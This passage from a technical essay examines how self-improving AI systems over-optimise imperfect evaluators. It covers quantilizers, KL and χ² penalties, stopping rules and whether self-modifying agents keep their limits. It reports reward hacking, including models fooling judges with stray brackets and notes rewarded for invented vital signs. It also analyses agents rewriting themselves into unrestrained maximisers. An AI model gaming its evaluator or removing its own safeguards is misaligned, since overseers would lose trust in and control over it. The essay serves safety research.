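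A changing system can also make its evaluator out of date, as with the bank whose interest rates affect who defaults. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually shift its user's tastes. The evaluator modelled the same process but underestimated the shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the evaluator's scores correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the version it ranked highest produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

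A self-improvement loop can make a system worse even when its evaluator measures without error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a test with a time limit. Suppose a program answers 20 questions correctly, but too slowly for any to count. Each round, it gives up two slow correct answers in exchange for one fast one. Each change raises the timed score, so the acceptance rule keeps it. After ten rounds, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10, but the number of questions the program can answer has fallen from 20 to 10. The paper's proposed remedy is to keep the short limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally repeat the test with a longer one.

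## Does staying close to an earlier version prevent over-optimisation?

Evaluators tend to be most reliable on outputs like those that people have already checked. Evaluator errors should therefore do less harm when a system stays close to an earlier, trusted version. How much less depends on how designers measure closeness and whether the trusted version stays the same from round to round.

### The quantilizer

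In 2015, Jessica Taylor devised the quantilizer, an agent that favours high-scoring actions without always taking the top one. It starts with a base probability distribution over possible actions and ranks them by expected utility. It then keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

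The coding agent could quantilize by having a trusted earlier version write 1,000 drafts of its page of instructions, scoring them all, and choosing at random among the top ten. This version is easy to build, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. It becomes impractical only when q, the fraction of drafts the agent chooses from, is so small that it would need too many drafts.

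To see what the method guarantees, write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have P(a) = 0. Those inside have their probability scaled up by 1/q, so that the total is 1 again. Every action therefore satisfies P(a) ≤ B(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

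Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the trusted version would cause a disaster one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer would cause one at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous or why the evaluator overrates them. A satisficer, which accepts any option above a threshold, has no such guarantee, because it may choose a disastrous option however rare that option is under the base distribution.

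No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. All the harm might come from a single action, so the guarantee can hold for every possible pattern of harm only if no action a has a probability above B(a)/q. A quantilizer maximises the expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as they are allowed until none is left. Picking the best of 100 base drafts obeys the same cap as a 1% quantilizer, because it never makes any draft more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. But its pick beats 99.0% of base drafts on average, compared with 99.5% for the quantilizer.

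The best q depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution already causes. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the base distribution causes average harm k, measured in the same units. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2 and causes average harm of at most k/q. Subtracting this maximum harm from the score gives a guaranteed value of 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). If k = 0.01, the best choice is the top 14%, which guarantees a value of 0.86. Imitating the base distribution guarantees 0.49, and a 1% quantilizer guarantees about 0, because harm of up to 1 could offset its average score of nearly 1.

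The guarantee provides almost no protection when the base distribution is poor. In the earlier example, 2% of the agent's drafts were hacks that outscored everything else. Choosing at random from the top half selects a hack 4% of the time and gives an average quality of 0.88, slightly better than taking the best of four drafts. Choosing from the top 2% selects a hack every time.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of a company's routine decisions eventually gain it $1 million and half lose it $1 million, for reasons nobody foresees. The average effect is zero, but the average harm is $500,000. Capping a 1% quantilizer's expected harm at 100 times that amount, or $50 million, offers no protection because no decision can lose more than $1 million. If the highest-scoring 1% of decisions all happened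 to lose money, the quantilizer would lose $1 million every time.

The cap also gives weaker protection when decisions repeat. If an agent makes two separate choices, each capped at 100 times its base likelihood, some pairs of choices may become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. This doesn't matter if the harms of separate choices simply add up, because the expected total then stays within 100 times its base level. But harm can depend on the combination. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution, so no single trade can exceed twice its base likelihood. If another program records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the record as code, the agent could still write a malicious program one trade at a time.

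### When each round becomes the next base

People running an improvement loop may be tempted to treat its latest version as the new trusted version. With a 1% quantilizer, doing so multiplies the cap on risk by 100 each round. A disaster with a base risk of one in a million has a maximum risk of one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second, and 1 after the third, when the guarantee no longer limits the risk at all.

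The calculation is exact if the disastrous option has the highest score and the ranking stays the same. Three rounds then select the top 1% of the top 1% of the top 1%, which is only that option.

Designers can keep the guarantee in two simple ways. The first is to keep drawing candidates from the original base distribution, so that the risk never exceeds one in 10,000, even after a thousand rounds of better ranking. This gives up most of the compounding that makes self-improvement attractive. The second is to divide a fixed allowance among the rounds. To stay within a factor of 100 after ten rounds, each round has to keep the top 63% of candidates, since 0.63^10 is about 0.01.

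### The KL penalty

Language-model training usually relies on a softer restraint. Instead of capping how much more likely each output may become, developers subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the base model. The system then maximises

E[r] − λ · KL(P‖B),

where r is the reward from the evaluator and λ is the strength of the penalty. To find the best P, define

P*(a) = B(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)/Z,

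where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence turns the objective into

λ ln Z − λ · KL(P‖P*).

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero when P equals P* and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore P*, which is the base probability times exp(reward/strength), rescaled to sum to one. With a very strong penalty, this policy is almost the same as the base model, and as the penalty weakens towards zero, it concentrates on the top-scoring outputs.

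Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, describe a way to sample from roughly this distribution without any training. Their method draws n answers from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). The gap from the exact distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also use a small set of answers with trusted scores to set the weights of the base model and the reward, and a misleading reward can get a negative weight.

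A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the options, whereas a KL penalty also responds to the size of the score. Suppose a disastrous option has a base probability of one in a million, and everything else gets the same score. With a penalty of strength 1, the probability of disaster depends on how far the evaluator overrates it:

| Points by which the evaluator overrates the disaster | Probability under the KL penalty | Most that a 1% quantilizer allows |
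|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

Replacing the penalty with a firm limit on KL divergence helps less than one might expect. A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, but other policies within 4.6 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 38%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the base distribution. Because a logarithm grows slowly, making a few outputs vastly more likely adds little to the divergence. The quantilizer limits the ratio to at most 100 for every output.

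### Drift under a moving anchor

Moving the anchor weakens a KL restraint too. Suppose some feature of the system's behaviour follows a normal distribution, and each round shifts its mean by δ standard deviations. The KL divergence between successive rounds is δ²/2 nats, so a limit of 0.1 nats per round allows a shift of 0.447 standard deviations. After ten such shifts in the same direction, the mean has moved 4.47 standard deviations. The KL divergence from the start is then 4.47²/2, or 10 nats, although the ten per-round divergences add up to only 1 nat.

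In general, n equal moves in one direction produce n² times as much KL divergence from the starting version as one move. If the moves went in unrelated directions, the divergence would average only 1 nat after ten rounds. A loop that keeps using the same evaluator is more likely to keep moving in the same direction.

This matters for over-optimisation because quality depends on the total distance from the original version. If the true goal peaks 4 nats from the original, a loop that moves 0.1 nats per round passes the peak in its seventh round, although its recorded moves add up to 0.7 nats. Measuring each version against the original would reveal the problem. Guaranteeing a total distance of no more than 1 nat after ten rounds would require a limit of 0.01 nats per round.

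The formula for the best policy leads to the same conclusion. If each round starts from the previous round's best policy, it multiplies in another factor of exp(r/λ), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to B · exp(kr/λ). A single round with a penalty of strength λ/k would produce the same policy. Ten rounds with a moving anchor are therefore equivalent to one round with a tenth of the penalty, and the effective penalty approaches zero as the rounds continue.

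### Rare, enormous errors

A fixed anchor can also fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

A policy can stay close to the base model and still gain a lot of average reward by making huge rewards slightly more common. Suppose that under the base model, a reward exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³, so the average is 1.5. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.0003 nats. The new policy behaves like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000, so if those huge rewards are errors, performance on the true goal has hardly changed. If the rewards instead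 followed an exponential distribution with the same average, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 4.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might not find such a policy. They think it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would keep growing, which could still improve performance on the true goal. They also found little to exploit in the existing reward models they tested. The highest-scoring text that their search found for Starling 7B-alpha was so improbable under the base model that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of about 0.02 points in average reward.

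Bounding the reward removes this problem and makes the KL penalty more like a quantilizer. If every reward lies between 0 and m, exp(r/λ) lies between 1 and exp(m/λ). Z is therefore at least 1, so the best policy makes no output more than exp(m/λ) times as likely as it was under the anchor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength 0.22, this cap is about 100, the same as for a 1% quantilizer. As with the quantilizer, the cap compounds each time the anchor moves.

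The bound has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that if a system instead maximises a bounded function of its average reward, every near-optimal policy stays very close to the base model and gains almost nothing on the true goal. Bounding rewards also doesn't correct an evaluator that gives full marks to cheating.

### An anchor that is only a copy

The arguments so far assume that the base distribution represents behaviour people trust. In practice, it is usually a model trained to imitate that behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues, argues that staying close to such an imitator can be a weak restraint.

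An imitator that learns by Bayesian reasoning assigns some probability to every explanation that fits its data. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful person might cause a disaster one time in a billion. The imitator has no data on the person in that situation, so it might estimate the chance at one in 1,000. A system that committed to the disastrous course would diverge from the person by 20.7 nats, but from the imitator by only 6.9. That divergence may be small for a long task, because the imitator predicts more of the same once the behaviour has begun.

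The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which builds on earlier work by Cohen and colleagues. It uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives action A a 90% chance and action B 10%, while another gives each 50%. The pessimistic imitator then gives A 50% and B 10%, and asks for help the remaining 40% of the time. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the set of models is broad enough, a KL penalty against this imitator is at least as strong as one against the person.

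The drawback is that somebody has to answer the requests for help. In the extreme case, the plausible models disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero, which makes every policy infinitely far from the anchor. In a self-improving system, this would happen most often when it tried something new.

### A stricter measure of distance

Another approach keeps the anchor but replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which is the average of (P/B − 1)² under the base distribution. Because χ² divergence squares the ratio where KL divergence takes a logarithm, it grows very quickly when a policy makes rare outputs common. The heavy-tailed trick above has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

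This leads to a guarantee that requires no assumption about tails beyond a finite variance. If an error averages zero under the base distribution and has standard deviation σ there, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average under the new policy to σ√χ². Now measure both the proxy and the true goal in standard deviations from their base averages, and let ρ be their correlation under the base distribution. It follows that

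gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ.

For example, with ρ = 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. The χ² limit is still looser than a quantilizer's cap. A 1% quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 99, and other policies within that limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1%. That is 100 times the quantilizer's cap but far below the 38% that the matching KL limit allows.

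Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a χ² penalty can ensure real improvement. Its penalty compares how often the new and earlier policies visit each situation, a quantity called the occupancy measure. The usual method compares the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations, as when a driver holds the wheel slightly to the left for a minute.

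They estimated this difference with a second network trained to tell the two policies apart, and tested it in several simulated environments known for reward hacking. In every environment, penalising occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising actions. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and often reached a higher true reward. The proof requires the proxy to correlate with the true goal under the base policy, so a bad starting policy undermines this method too.

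### Correcting the evaluator first

The restraint can be weaker if the evaluator has fewer serious errors. Developers often check an AI judge by having experts label some of the base model's outputs. This check works badly if the judge overrates something the base model rarely produces, because the sample will probably contain no examples of it.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose correcting the judge on the kinds of output that optimisation is likely to produce. They optimise a trial copy of the model against the uncorrected judge and sample its outputs, keeping the less likely ones more often than the common ones. Experts label this sample, the developers use the labels to correct the judge, and the real optimisation then starts from the original model. If the judge overrates K different bad outputs, any method needs on the order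 of K log K labels to find them all. In a simplified setting, their method needs only about that many. When those outputs make up a fraction ε of what the base model produces, sampling from the base model takes about 1/ε times as many labels.

They tested this on questions where the user had said they believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary outputs still left the rate above 33%, but using 256 labels on targeted outputs reduced it to 2.1%. This was an easy case, because the researchers allowed only two possible answers to each question and replaced the judge's score with the truth wherever they had a label.

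A more realistic test used AI-written medical notes. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. The researchers labelled eight notes and had another model rewrite the judge's instructions.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
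| Judge corrected with targeted notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The targeted labels prevented the damage but produced almost no improvement over the starting model. GPT-5.6 Terra judged quality in place of physicians, so the results measure agreement with a stronger model, which may itself miss some problems.

### Why moving the anchor can help

Given the drift calculation, one would expect a moving anchor to do worse than a fixed one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the opposite in most of their tests on summarising Reddit posts. They trained small language models against a reward model, with a larger reward model as the true goal. In one version the KL penalty always referred to the starting model. In the other, the anchor moved to the current model at regular intervals, typically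 every 200 steps. The figures show how often the larger model preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary:

| Model | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also showed that k rounds with a moving anchor have the same ideal policy as one round with a penalty k times weaker. To check whether this equivalence explained the gains, they compared a moving anchor with a penalty of 0.3 against a fixed anchor with a penalty of 0.06. After five resets, the two reached similar proxy rewards, as predicted, but the true reward was much higher with the moving anchor. Gradually weakening the penalty with a fixed anchor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

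Their explanation is that the two methods reach different policies on the way to the same theoretical optimum. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks and the model settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate in flatter regions. This makes sense if similar outputs have similar true scores, because a reward model that gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers must then be wrong about at least one.

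The drift calculation shows that a moving anchor puts no limit on the total distance a model can drift. In the experiment, a moving anchor still worked better than a fixed one, but it was reset only a limited number of times, with a strong penalty each time, so the result doesn't show that resetting forever is safe. The advantage was also less clear on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where the moving anchor beat the fixed one for only one of three model sizes.

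If flatness is what helps, a system can pursue it directly. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the gradient, so training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers estimate the effect of this penalty by moving the parameters a tiny distance along the gradient, measuring the gradient again and comparing the two. This more than doubled the time for each update, from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds anyway.

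The comparison covered AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers, and school mathematics problems, where a small model scored the answers during training. For the mathematics problems, the table shows how many answers were correct.

| Task and model size | No restraint | Fixed KL penalty | Moving anchor | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
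| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | Not tested | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | Not tested | 67.8% |

The larger mathematics model had solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so optimising without restraint almost destroyed its ability to solve them. In the unrestrained mathematics runs, models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and made-up formatting tags. The gradient penalty did best in every row, but the KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage in the mathematics tests because the researchers did not tune its strength for them.

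The gradient penalty does not guarantee that the system stays close to the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues warn that an evaluator could be wrong over a broad, flat region, and that their method might then steer the system into it. They saw no such case, but an evaluator that consistently rewards flattery or length might be one. The theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text is discrete.

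### Stopping before the goal falls

A loop can also do without an anchor if it stops before it over-optimises. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that requires only one fact about the true goal, roughly how far it differs from the proxy.

A policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, which here is a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The average reward is then a weighted sum of the entries, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. After removing differences that can't affect which policy is better, the difference between the proxy and the true goal is the angle between their directions. An angle of zero means they rank all policies identically.

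The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation first moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which also improves the true goal as long as the angle between them is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, even though that may lower the true goal. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true goal grows as optimisation continues.

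Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true goal is within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the path makes an angle of φ + θ with the true goal, which falls once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy rises by ‖R‖cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R‖ is its steepest possible rate. The safe condition, φ + θ ≤ 90°, is therefore the same as

proxy gain per unit of distance ≥ ‖R‖ sin θ.

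The loop has to stop as soon as progress falls to a certain fraction of its steepest rate. It has to stop earlier if the angle between the true goal and the proxy may be larger. The fraction is 17% for an angle of 10 degrees, 50% for 30 degrees and 87% for 60 degrees.

If the true goal lies within the assumed angle, performance on it can't have fallen before that point. If progress per unit of distance only declines, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. When progress is less regular, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but it still prevents a fall in performance on the true goal.

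Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in thousands of small simulated worlds, including grids, decision trees and randomly generated environments. Ordinary optimisation eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented this every time. But it also lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation when the reward for any goal within the angle would start to fall, even though the reward for most of them would still have risen. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

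The rule is therefore best suited to cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. It also depends heavily on the estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the system may over-optimise as badly as if there were no rule. Developers could estimate the angle by having experts score a sample of behaviour, but a self-improving system can gain abilities that the sample didn't cover. Each new ability adds actions that policies can include, and an evaluator whose scores closely matched the true goal on the old actions may not match it on the new ones.

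## Would a self-modifying agent keep its own limits?

An agent that can rewrite itself may be able to remove a quantilizer's cap, a KL penalty or a stopping rule. Whether it would do so depends on how it judges its own design.

Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent reflectively stable with respect to a property if it will choose only designs with that property when it rewrites itself or builds a successor. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of designs like its own, though it may also approve of others. Suppose the coding agent's page limits it to changing one sentence per round. The agent is consistent if it is willing to copy this limit into its next page, but stable only if it would refuse to write a page without the limit.

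Stability does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent that cares only about making paperclips is stable in that respect, because it would build only successors with the same goal.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the researcher Stuart Armstrong considered a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, it has no reason to turn more of the world into paperclips. But suppose it can edit its own code. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

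E[U if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists].

Any plan that would get a satisficer to its target would also work for a maximiser. If the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself as a maximiser, the rewrite is the easier route to the target. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

The inequality shows only that the change is acceptable. A commenter asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough would make the change, and Armstrong answered that it would be indifferent, since nothing in its design determines the choice. He had tried requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target from then on. But such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because no bad news could then lower its expectations.

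Another commenter, BruceyB, found a case where the satisficer has to change. A contestant on a game show, whose target is again nine paperclips, starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she will take the nine, because they meet her target. Before the toss, she compares her options:

| Design | If she loses the toss | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
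|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Only the maximiser reaches the target, so she rewrites herself as one.

The example depends on the contestant choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a complete plan, she would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to change her design. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that can commit in this way would behave like a maximiser anyway. That is true on this show because only the best plan reaches the target. If the target were 8.5, both plans would reach it and she could choose between them by any rule.

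A rule against self-modification would not solve the problem, because a satisficer can also build a separate program to gather resources for it, and that program might keep running after the satisficer had stopped. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that an agent can also drift gradually into maximising without a major rewrite, because at many steps in its reasoning it could take the top-ranked candidate as easily as a random good one.

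### Capping the utility

Several commenters thought Armstrong should have capped utility itself. Suppose paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to the contestant, so her utility is the number she has, up to nine. Her expected utility is then 8.5 whichever design she chooses, so she has no reason to change. The cap also makes her refuse long shots. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of winning 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer but worth almost nothing to the capped agent.

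Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser. The cap doesn't make it moderate either, because the agent can always bring its expected utility slightly closer to the cap. In Arbital's example, an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. After painting one car, it may be 99.9% sure that a pink car exists. Painting another could raise that to 99.99%, and the AI might go on to turn everything within reach into pink cars to become slightly more certain.

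One could instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The AI would then not have to maximise that chance, but the rule would still allow it to choose a plan with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme, or to turn itself into a maximiser.

### Aiming for the middle

According to the basic AI drives thesis, almost any agent that can modify itself will turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser. Armstrong published two counterexamples in April 2017. Both involve an agent that tries to keep its expected utility within a range, so it fails if that utility is either too high or too low.

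In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two, aiming for an expected utility between 4 and 6. Always taking the better action gives (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or 8.3, which is too high. Always taking the worse one gives 1.7, which is too low. The four other ways of ranking the actions give 3.3 or 6.7, so no consistent ranking works. Choosing at random gives 5, and so does a circular rule that picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No utility maximiser could follow the circular rule.

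For a satisficer, more expected utility is never worse, so it can accept whatever a maximiser would choose. An agent with a target range has to reject some of those choices because they exceed its upper limit.

*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* shows that the protection depends on the range. Here the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it picks. Always picking the larger gives 2/3 on average, so an agent aiming for a narrow range around 2/3 would behave almost exactly like a maximiser. One aiming for 25/48 could take the larger number when both exceed ½ and otherwise pick at random, which corresponds to no natural utility function. (Armstrong's post gives 19/48, an arithmetic slip.)

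The design is also not reflectively stable. Suppose the three actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, and the agent is left with only 0 and 4. Its expected utility then cannot exceed 4, so it would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand to follow a rule whose average over all three cases falls within the range. It can also have reasons to avoid or erase information. Armstrong identifies a more practical flaw: the agent may randomise between an extreme plan and a useless one. An even chance of 10 or 0 averages 5, but the agent still carries out the plan worth 10 half the time, even if that plan is dangerous.

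### What holds a quantilizer in place

Arbital sees more promise in the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, because it is not equally content to become a maximiser. The reason lies in what the agent believes about its score. Let U be the score and V the true utility, and suppose the agent knows only that they differ by at most ε on average under the base distribution B:

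Σ B(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε.

All of the error might fall on a single action a, where it could be as large as ε/B(a). An agent that prepares for the worst therefore values a policy P at

E[U] − ε · (the largest value of P(a)/B(a)).

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.001, and the action "replace myself with a maximiser" has a base probability of one in a million. An agent certain to choose this action could lose up to 1,000 points, far more than any score could offset. A 1% quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as its base probability, so its expected loss from this action is at most 0.1 points. Under this belief, some quantilizer is always the best policy.

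This argument depends mostly on the bound ε. A commenter on Diffractor's post *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* argued that the bound hides most of the difficulty of reflective stability. A quantilizing program selects actions only by score, so it would not reject one for being a rewrite. Suppose that one action in 1,000 under the base distribution builds an unrestrained maximiser, and that these actions have the highest scores. Choosing from a smaller top fraction then makes building a maximiser more likely, as with the coding agent's hacks. A 1% quantilizer builds one 10% of the time, and a 0.1% quantilizer always does.

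If the bound holds with ε at 0.001, those maximisers overstate their value by at most one point on average, which could still be the whole range of the score. If it doesn't hold, the harm has no limit. Imitating people may help, since people have no random choice in their code to remove, but programmers often write optimisers. Verifying the bound is also awkward, because someone would have to run the supposedly safe base policy often enough to see its most dangerous behaviour.

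Rewriting in small steps also weakens the protection, because the caps on separate choices multiply. Suppose an agent chooses each edit to its own code at random from the top half, which can at most double the edit's base probability. If a series of edits that would remove the random choice has a base probability of one in a million, the agent's chance of completing it is at most about 0.1% when the series has ten edits. With 20 edits the cap is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

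The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for problems with a finite list of situations, treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward. The resulting policy depends only on the current situation, and a reasonably fast algorithm can find it. But a system that keeps giving itself new abilities has no finite list of situations to start from.

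Abram Demski's recursive quantilization addresses the possibility that nobody knows which base distribution is safe. The agent could learn one from people, but learning involves a search, and a search can exploit flaws in the feedback. So the agent quantilizes that search as well, which requires another base distribution, and so on at each level. Demski suggested learning one distribution for all the levels at once, something like a general human sense of which ways of solving a problem are not suspicious. The agent would start with very broad assumptions, barely optimise, and ask many questions.

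The questions soon become very hard to answer. People judge plans at the lowest level, then whether a distribution contains only plans that the evaluator scores correctly, and then distributions over distributions. Demski described the idea as fairly hopeless but worth exploring, and thought it would need a huge advance in making AI systems transparent.

### Building the doubt into the goal

There is a general argument that a self-modifying agent would not keep choosing at random. If its options score 10, 9 and 8, choosing among them at random gives 9 on average, while always taking the first gives 10. An average can never exceed the highest score in it, so an agent with an ordinary utility function gains by removing the randomness, unless the options are exactly tied.

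Diffractor proposes replacing the utility function with an infrafunction, which is in effect a set of possible utility functions. The agent judges each policy by whichever function in the set rates it lowest. For instance, suppose the true goal gives one point either only for action A or only for action B. Either action alone scores 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected score of ½ under both goals. Under the infrafunction, the coin toss is strictly better than either action, so a smarter agent would have no reason to drop it.

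Under this scheme, the best policy is a quantilizer if the set contains every utility function whose average error under the base distribution is at most ε. If the bound is on the root-mean-square error instead, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. An action 3 points above the threshold gets three times the factor of an action 1 point above it. This version limits the same squared ratio as the χ² penalty. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the worst case lowers every action's score by the same amount, so the agent picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution could produce.

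Diffractor proved that an agent with an infrafunction expects to do at least as well by keeping it, and updating it by a fixed rule as events unfold, as by switching to any other goal. However, this rule depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two goals is the true one, and a coin toss determines what it can do. On heads, it gets 10 points under the first goal whatever it does. On tails, it divides its effort between the first goal, for up to 4 points, and the second, for up to 3. Before the toss, the plan with the best worst case is to put all the effort after tails into the second goal, because heads already provides points under the first. This plan averages 5 points under the first goal and 1.5 under the second, so its worst case is 1.5. An agent that saw tails and ignored heads would instead divide its effort to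 get 1.71 points under each goal. Averaged over both sides of the coin, its worst case would be only 0.86. To remain stable, the agent has to keep giving weight to heads even after the coin lands tails.

The same critic of the bound also worried that an agent that avoids unfamiliar outcomes would have a reason to stop people from bringing them about. An agent that avoids only unfamiliar policies of its own would not have that reason, but it might not recognise that a program it had built was about to cause trouble.

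### The other-izer problem

The theorem about infrafunctions also assumes that the agent can find the exact best policy, so it leaves open how a real agent would work. Arbital's *Other-izing* seeks a decision rule that suits an agent with limited computing power and is preferably reflectively stable. It reviews the existing rules and finds each inadequate.

Maximising would require the agent to compare every possible action. Satisficing is easier but wasteful. If the target expected utility is 0.95 and some policy achieves 0.98, a satisficer might follow that policy 97% of the time and do something worthless the other 3%. A meliorizer replaces its current policy only with one that has higher expected utility. It would approve of another meliorizer, but it might prefer to become a maximiser.

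The coding agent is roughly a meliorizer, since it keeps a new page only if that page scores higher than the old one. Its acceptance rule therefore does not specially protect any limit written on the page.

Ideally, according to Arbital, the rule would also have an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimises, and that setting would apply to everything the agent builds. An agent set to optimise mildly could then build another mild agent, but the work of a hard-optimising subordinate would count towards the first agent's limit. Nobody has found a rule with all of these properties.

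### Why an agent cannot fully trust its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits how far an agent can avoid bad rewrites by demanding a mathematical proof that each one is safe. The theorem states that if a consistent proof system T, at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, proves "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. T can therefore confirm the reliability of its own proofs only for statements that it can prove anyway.

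To see why, write □φ for "T proves φ". Arithmetic is rich enough to contain a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. The argument then runs as follows:

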